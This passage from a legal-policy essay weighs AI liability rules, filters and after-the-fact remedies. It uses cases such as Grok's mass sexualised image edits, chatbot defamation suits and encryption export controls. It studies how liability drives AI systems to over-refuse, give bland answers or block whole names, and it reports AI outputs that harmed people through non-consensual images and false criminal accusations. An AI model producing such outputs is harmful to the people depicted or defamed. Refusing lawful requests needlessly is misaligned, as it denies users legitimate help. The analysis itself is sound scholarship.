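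The state noticed that xAI had counted suspended accounts, reports and even arrests, but had described the lawful pictures only as "many" and a "wide range". The lack of a count could hurt xAI's overbreadth claim, which under *Hansen* depends on proportions.

xAI is unusually well placed to supply the numbers. Reviewers could compare a sample of prompts that Grok refused in Minnesota with its responses to the same prompts in neighbouring Wisconsin. If xAI lifted the restrictions after October 2, it could also compare Minnesota before and after the pause. Even then, the figures would leave out people who had stopped asking. They also could not show whether an order to install a particular filter would have suppressed less, because Minnesota never tried one.

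### Doubtful notices and unread articles

Copyright provides more evidence of how fear of damages affects websites. American law protects a website from damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked by hand about 1,800 of the more than 108 million removal requests in their data, which copyright owners or their agents had sent over six months in 2013. About 4% plainly targeted the wrong material, and about 28% more raised other doubts, for example because the law might have permitted the use. Some of the companies they interviewed said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because wrongly refusing could expose them to damages.

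The share of bad requests was therefore somewhere between 4% and about a third, depending on how many of the doubtful ones were wrong. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search, so the figures may not hold for other services. The three researchers also counted requests rather than removals, and Google refused some requests. Their interviews are better evidence that liability causes over-removal, but cannot measure how much it causes.

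The American website Craigslist closed its personal ads section in March 2018, within days of Congress passing a law against websites that promote prostitution. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people had used the section lawfully, to look for dates or friends. Three years later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. The offence required proof that a website's operator meant to promote or facilitate prostitution, so even a demanding intent requirement does not always reassure a company. Craigslist was probably also worried about civil lawsuits and the cost of defending itself. One closure cannot show how most companies behave, but this one removed more lawful expression than many filters would.

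Users can be afraid as well. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from early 2012 to the summer of 2014. After newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about American internet surveillance in June 2013, views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method of calculation, and stayed lower. Other groups of articles did not show the same fall.

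Reading about al-Qaeda is lawful, and no one had announced a penalty for it. But the view counts do not show who the readers were or why they read. Interest in terrorism may have been unusually high before June because of the Boston Marathon bombing that April, and news from the Middle East can sharply change an individual article's views. The comparison articles help account for Wikipedia-wide changes, but are less useful for separating out the effects of terrorism news. Penney's results make a chilling effect plausible but do not establish its exact size.

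Penney's evidence is about surveillance, so it is little help in predicting how a company responds to a damages claim. It is more relevant to remedies that depend on identifying users, such as suspending accounts. Some people who know that a company monitors conversations for this purpose will not ask about poisons. Such remedies can discourage harmless questions even if the company never blocks one.

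### Bland answers and missing names

Refusing to answer is only one way for a company to reduce its risk. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley warn in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that liability affects how companies design their models, and can push the models towards bland or slanted answers. A company that fears libel suits could train its chatbot to avoid saying anything bad about anyone. The chatbot would stop slandering the dentist, but it also would not tell a patient about a surgeon's real criminal convictions.

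Such answers favour whoever is likely to sue. A politician with lawyers can make criticism expensive for a company, but nobody sues the company for leaving out a true scandal. The user gets a fluent reply and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Neither a count of refusals nor xAI's figure for moderated prompts would detect this problem.

Late in 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped in the middle of an answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. OpenAI did not publicly explain the block on his name, but the most likely reason is fear of a lawsuit. The block protected Hood from more false claims, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that he was a whistleblower, and it affected everyone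 else named Brian Hood.

Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises a similar argument from a challenge to Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The argument is that companies liable for disparities between groups will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, whatever caused them. Colorado would reply that the law's purpose is to remove unjustified disparities. As with Minnesota's pictures, we would need to see which outputs changed to judge the argument.

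Henderson and colleagues want judges and lawmakers to consider which designs a rule will reward, but they do not conclude that AI companies should be immune. That is sensible, because immunity also distorts answers. A company that never pays for libel has less reason to stop its chatbot from falsely saying that someone was convicted of a crime.

### Liability rules that might suppress less

The size of the penalty strongly affects how cautious a company will be. For the company that earns one cent from each edited picture, suppose, with invented figures, that an edit is worth $1 to the user and an unlawful edit does $20,000 of harm. Ideally, the company would refuse an edit only if the chance of such harm were above about one in 20,000. The table shows when it would actually refuse if it had to pay a penalty for every unlawful edit.

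| Payment for each unlawful edit | The company refuses if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| $20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| $500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| $200 | 1 in 20,000 |

Even damages that exactly match the harm make the company a hundred times too cautious, because it earns only a hundredth of what the picture is worth to the user. A cap of $200 would correct this but leave the victim $19,800 short. A state could cover the difference from a public fund or make the person who requested the picture pay it. But many victims never learn which service made a picture. If only one unlawful edit in a hundred led to payment, full damages of $20,000 would cost the company an average of $200 per unlawful edit, the same as a $200 cap paid every time. The best penalty therefore depends on how often victims find out, which nobody knows precisely.

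Under a negligence standard, the company would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, so once it had installed a reasonable filter it would have little reason to refuse more pictures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court let states use a standard like this when private citizens sue for libel. It generally limited those plaintiffs to compensation for actual injury unless the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Minnesota could add a defence for providers that take reasonable care. A jury would then have to decide whether xAI's "rigorous protections" were good enough, a question that is irrelevant under the present law.

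The drawback of negligence is that nobody knows in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. The economists John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in the 1980s that such uncertainty can lead companies to take too much care or too little. Companies also have to pay to defend cases they win. The justices in *Counterman* considered negligence too weak a standard for punishing threats as crimes, so a legislature would be safer using it for compensation than for prison sentences.

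A safe harbour offers more certainty by protecting a company from damages if it meets published conditions, such as testing its model before release and responding to complaints within a day. Amodei would reject complete protection of this kind, because he wants liability to remain alongside regulation. If one condition is a filter that catches 99% of a list of forbidden prompts, and damages without the protection would ruin the company, the state has in effect ordered the filter. A legislature could make that order less dangerous by also limiting how many harmless prompts the filter may block.

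Unlike the other rules, that would address how little the company loses when it blocks wrongly. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a related idea in a laboratory experiment, *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement* (2022). Some participants played websites deciding whether to remove material, and others played creators who could object. When creators could take a dispute to an outside body, and the website had to pay the fee if it had been wrong, websites removed lawful material less often and creators objected more often. Players risking small sums in a laboratory may not behave like a company facing a $500,000 penalty, and a person refused one picture may not bother to object even if objecting is free. An American company could also argue, as Barthold does about guardrails, that its refusals are editorial choices, so a fee for wrongful refusals would penalize its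 own speech.

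## Whether later remedies repair the harm and whether blocks prevent it

A liability law can make an AI company more careful without repairing anything for the people its product has already harmed. A filter may not prevent harm, because the user may get the blocked answer somewhere else. If AI outputs are protected speech, a court would have to consider both problems before letting a government impose a filter, because *Nebraska Press* requires judges to ask whether a milder measure would work and whether the restraint itself would. A company that chooses its own filter doesn't have to ask these questions, but it has good reason to.

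### How fast a takedown has to be

Taking down a harmful post prevents only the harm it would have caused afterwards. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled how much harm a removal deadline can avoid. In their model, a harmful post prompts some people to add harmful posts of their own, which prompt others to do the same.

Their model describes the spread with two numbers. One, written n\*, is the average number of further harmful posts that a post directly produces if it stays up. The other is the half-life, the time a post takes to produce half of them. As long as n\* is below 1 the discussion eventually dies out, and one post leads to 1/(1 − n\*) posts in all, counting itself. If the platform removes every harmful post after a fixed delay, each post directly produces a smaller number, m. The share of the harm that removal avoids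 is then

1 − (1 − n\*)/(1 − m)

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022, about 479,000 of them tagged #climatescam and 279,000 tagged #americafirst or a variant. In a typical climate discussion, n\* was 0.75 and the half-life was about seven and a half minutes. Left alone, one post would lead to a total of four. After 24 hours, the post has produced about 86% of its direct offspring, so m is about 0.65 and the total falls only to about 2.8. A 24-hour deadline therefore avoids about 29% of the harm, compared with about 13% in a typical #americafirst discussion.

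The same formulas, applied to other delays, show that most of the harm can no longer be avoided after an hour. Removal after one hour would avoid about 47% of the harm in the climate discussion and 23% in the other discussion. Removal after 48 hours would avoid about 26% and 12%, not much less than removal after 24 hours.

Removal is more effective against the posts that provoke the most imitation, because each post it prevents would have led to more posts. It is also more effective on slower platforms. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives for posts of 24 minutes on Twitter, 20 hours on Instagram and nearly nine days on YouTube.

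Two of the model's assumptions make takedowns look more effective. The first is that the clock starts when a post appears, whereas a legal deadline usually starts when somebody complains. The second is that the platform also removes, on time, every harmful post that the original prompts. The tweets were political opinions, which may spread differently from threats or intimate pictures.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, estimated how long platforms take to remove illegal material, using reports that platforms filed with the European Union in 2024. It stayed up for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube, where most of the cases concerned copyright. In their simulation of a social network, removal within a day on average cut the number of people who saw illegal material by about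 60%, while removal after more than 46 days made no real difference to how much of it was circulating. The 60% looks better than Schneider and Rizoiu's figures partly because an average of one day includes many posts that are removed within an hour or two.

Platforms usually respond within a day of receiving a complaint, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone complains. A stricter deadline for answering complaints would not shorten that earlier delay.

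### Grok and the 48-hour rule

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok posted the result publicly. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women, or about 140 a minute.

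The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. About 23,000 of them showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The group used an AI tool to classify a sample and did not look at the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of invented people. The total was probably between the two estimates, but neither measures how many real people Grok undressed without their consent.

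xAI limited photo editing to paying users on January 9, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. By then the people in the existing pictures could hope only for removal.

The main federal law on removal, the Take It Down Act, was not yet fully in force. President Trump had signed it in May 2025, giving platforms a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent, along with any identical copies they know about, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The duty covers AI fakes as well as real photographs.

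Even if the duty had applied in January, it would have helped only some of the victims. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it would not have applied to many of the bikini pictures. A victim has to find a picture before she can report it, and if somebody generates a slightly different version, she has to report that one too. Platforms may also remove lawful pictures, because the Act protects a platform that removes one in good faith but penalises a platform that fails to remove an unlawful one.

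The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, can seek up to $53,088 per violation. In May the FTC warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools that they seemed to have no process for removal requests. In September it was still asking the public, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that missed the deadline. No FTC lawsuit or fine under the Act appears to have become public by early December, so nobody yet knows how the agency will treat a large platform that breaks the rule.

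Prosecutors have made more use of the part of the Act that makes publishing such images a crime. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under it, received 15 years in prison for offences that also included cyberstalking and threats, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. In June 2026 the U.S. government seized two web addresses used to publish hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls the seizure the first of its kind under the Act.

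One seizure stopped the site from showing any of its pictures, so the women did not each have to file a request, but it could not remove copies that visitors had already saved. A judge approved the seizure on probable cause, before any trial, so Redish would want the owner to get a prompt hearing. According to Techdirt, victims of Grok's images are suing xAI, and police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them.

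### What people harmed by AI outputs have recovered

Few people have sued over what a chatbot said about them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine such suits in American courts by June 2026.

The radio host Mark Walters brought one of the first defamation suits over AI output. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights, and the answer included the false claim that Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI on June 5, 2023, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, almost two years later.

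*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen several warnings. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone reckless. He also had not shown any damage. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he admitted this under questioning, so there was no loss for the court to repair.

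The court's other two reasons could defeat claims by people who have lost a great deal. According to Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), the court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and on an expert's evidence that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. If a chatbot falsely says that a dentist is a convicted fraudster, some patients will change dentists even though they have seen the same warnings. Tedone doubts that courts can keep treating chatbot answers as obviously unreliable once people routinely trust them.

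Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers after an AI summary in Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. The company's executives tried to correct the error with Google's own tools and failed, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The company sued in March 2025 for more than $100 million. Ten months later, Quinn Emanuel reports, a federal court sent the case back to a state court, still with no ruling on whether Google was liable.

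James Keene's complaint suggests that notifying a company of an AI error does not always stop it. Keene, who was sent to befriend a prisoner while working undercover for the FBI, alleges that Google's AI summaries described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. This was probably a mix-up with the prisoner. Keene says he told Google, but false claims still appeared in late September 2026. A judge let part of his case proceed that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

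In July 2026 a Delaware judge also refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbot accused him of sexual assault, Claims Journal (2026) reports. He had earlier dropped a similar case against Meta after a settlement that made him an adviser on political bias in AI. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) says that technology companies settle most of these claims because they fear a precedent. A settlement may compensate one victim well, but later victims then have no ruling to rely on.

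Someone who mainly wants to stop a falsehood may value an injunction more than money. On June 12, 2026, a court held that an AI summary was Google's own content and that a warning to check the answer did not excuse Google. It ordered Google to stop making the false claims for the time being. ASIS International reports that Google will appeal. Even obeying the order would not identify the people who read the summary earlier and still believe it.

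Lawsuits over suicide and violence have produced no clear rule so far. *Garcia*, which Sewell Setzer's mother filed in October 2024, had settled by March 2026. While it was pending, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuit could not undo Setzer's death, but it helped bring about a block that may protect other children.

Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, thinks Garcia would probably have lost if the case had continued, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words. If judges in other cases agree, future families will have less bargaining power than she had. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says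 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) noted that the case was still at an early stage in July 2026, more than a year after the shooting.

Bad advice can also cause harm that money repairs only in part. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the answers often came with spiritual guidance. Damages could cover his hospital bills, but he will have to prove that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the chatbot, which is hard to show about a decision not to act.

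### When another model gives the same help

The cost rule for filters counted a loss as prevented whenever a filter caught a harmful request. To correct this, let s be the share of people the filter rightly stops who then get the same help elsewhere. The benefit of the filter becomes

h·d·(1−s)·(1−r)·L

A filter is worth less if the wrongdoers it stops can get help elsewhere, just as it is if a later remedy can repair the harm. In the invented example where remedies achieved nothing, the filter prevented $45,000 of loss and cost users $9,999. If 80% of the wrongdoers it stopped succeeded with another service, it would prevent only $9,000 of loss and would no longer be worth its cost.

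Nobody has measured s for chatbots, but the cases about intimate images suggest that it varies widely between users. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that Strahler used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, so a refusal from any one of them would hardly have slowed him down. Most of the people who used Grok in January were probably less persistent. Specialist "nudify" websites had existed for years, but Grok let people make the same kind of images with a one-line reply on a social network they already used. A block there would have stopped many people who would never have looked for such a website.

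The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 concerned more skilled users. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Blocking Fable 5 therefore kept very little from an attacker who could use any of them.

Anthropic did not publish the details of its tests, and a model may find a flaw more easily when the tester already knows where to look. The result also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A filter that keeps the public from using abilities that only Mythos 5 has could still prevent serious harm, even if a filter against routine bug-hunting does not.

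Such an advantage may not last long, especially once an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its weights) catches up. Users can run it on their own computers, where no company can screen their prompts, and can retrain it to stop refusing. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

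These are averages over many tests, and an open model could lag further on the one skill an attacker needs. Large models also require expensive hardware, which deters individuals more than foreign intelligence services. Still, a company that blocks a dangerous ability today should expect determined people to get something close to it within a year.

### What encryption controls delayed

The American government had the same trouble with encryption in the 1990s. Its export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, to make it harder for foreign governments and criminals to hide their messages. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, sued over these rules in 1995.

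In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein, partly because the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, no deadline applied once an application reached the president, and applicants could not get a proper review in court. In January 2000, before more judges could rehear the case, the government dropped most of the controls. Programmers could then put encryption source code on the internet if they notified officials.

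By that time the controls did little to keep encryption from anyone who looked for it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong methods. The rules also exempted printed books, so supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code, sent the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer. Secrecy had failed in much the same way in the *Progressive* case, when a reporter found the information in a library.

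The controls also did harm. American companies sold foreign customers software with deliberately weak keys, and many programs still accepted those keys long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them.

But the controls probably kept much foreign traffic easy to read for several years, because most people use whatever protection comes with their software, even though anyone determined could download something better. Defenders of AI filters similarly argue that a block can be useful even if it will eventually fail, as long as people use the delay to prepare.

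Anthropic had this in mind when it gave Mythos 5 to selected partners, who could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders find 1,000 serious flaws in a six-month lead, that software makers fix 700 of them, and that half of all customers install the fixes in time. When attackers catch up, 300 flaws will still be open at every customer and the other 700 at half of them, so the lead will have closed only 35% of the openings. That is worthwhile, but defenders would need to speed up repairs to get more from the same delay.

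Defenders also have to keep the tool during the delay, and under the June 2026 controls they did not. In an open letter cited by EFF, security experts complained that adversaries still had nearly as capable models.

A delay of a few months helps less against biological weapons than against software flaws, because vaccines take longer to develop and test than most flaws take to fix. Governments could use the time to require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what customers are buying. That would make dangerous instructions harder to use even after open-weight models could supply them. If nobody takes such steps, the block only postpones the danger, although a year without an epidemic is still valuable.

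### Which harms each method suits

Other sources of a harmful output undermine a block only when the user wants that output. A poisoner refused by one chatbot will try another. A patient who asks about a drug does not want the wrong dose and will not look for it elsewhere, so a filter that catches the mistake prevents the harm.

Mistakes are hard to recognise. The businessman Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X over claims in AI answers that a federal court had held him responsible for securities fraud. In fact, the American securities regulator had accused him of fraud, but a court had ruled against him only for selling unregistered securities. A filter would need the case history to detect the error. But once he had complained, the companies could have checked the court record and blocked that one claim.

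The judgements in the table are rough because courts have decided few cases and nobody has run a controlled test of whether blocks prevent crimes. The entry on cyberattacks follows Shavell's point about ability to pay.

| Harm | Do later remedies repair it? | Do blocks prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Partly. Money can replace lost business, but lawsuits take years and a correction misses many of the people who believed the story | Rarely before a complaint, because a filter cannot tell that the story is false. Often afterwards, if the company blocks the specific claim |
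| Intimate images | Poorly. Removal limits further viewing but does not reach saved copies | Partly. A block stops casual users, while determined ones find other tools |
| Bad advice | Yes for small sums of money, if the victim bothers to claim. No for death or lasting injury | Yes for well-understood dangers such as drug doses. Rarely for unusual mistakes |
| Cyberattack | Partly. Victims can restore systems from backups, but nobody can recall stolen data, and compensation is unlikely after a very large attack | For some months, if no other available model gives the same help. Longer if defenders use the time to fix flaws |
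| Biological weapons | No | Possibly, if the model offers help that the attacker cannot get elsewhere. Even a delay could save many lives |
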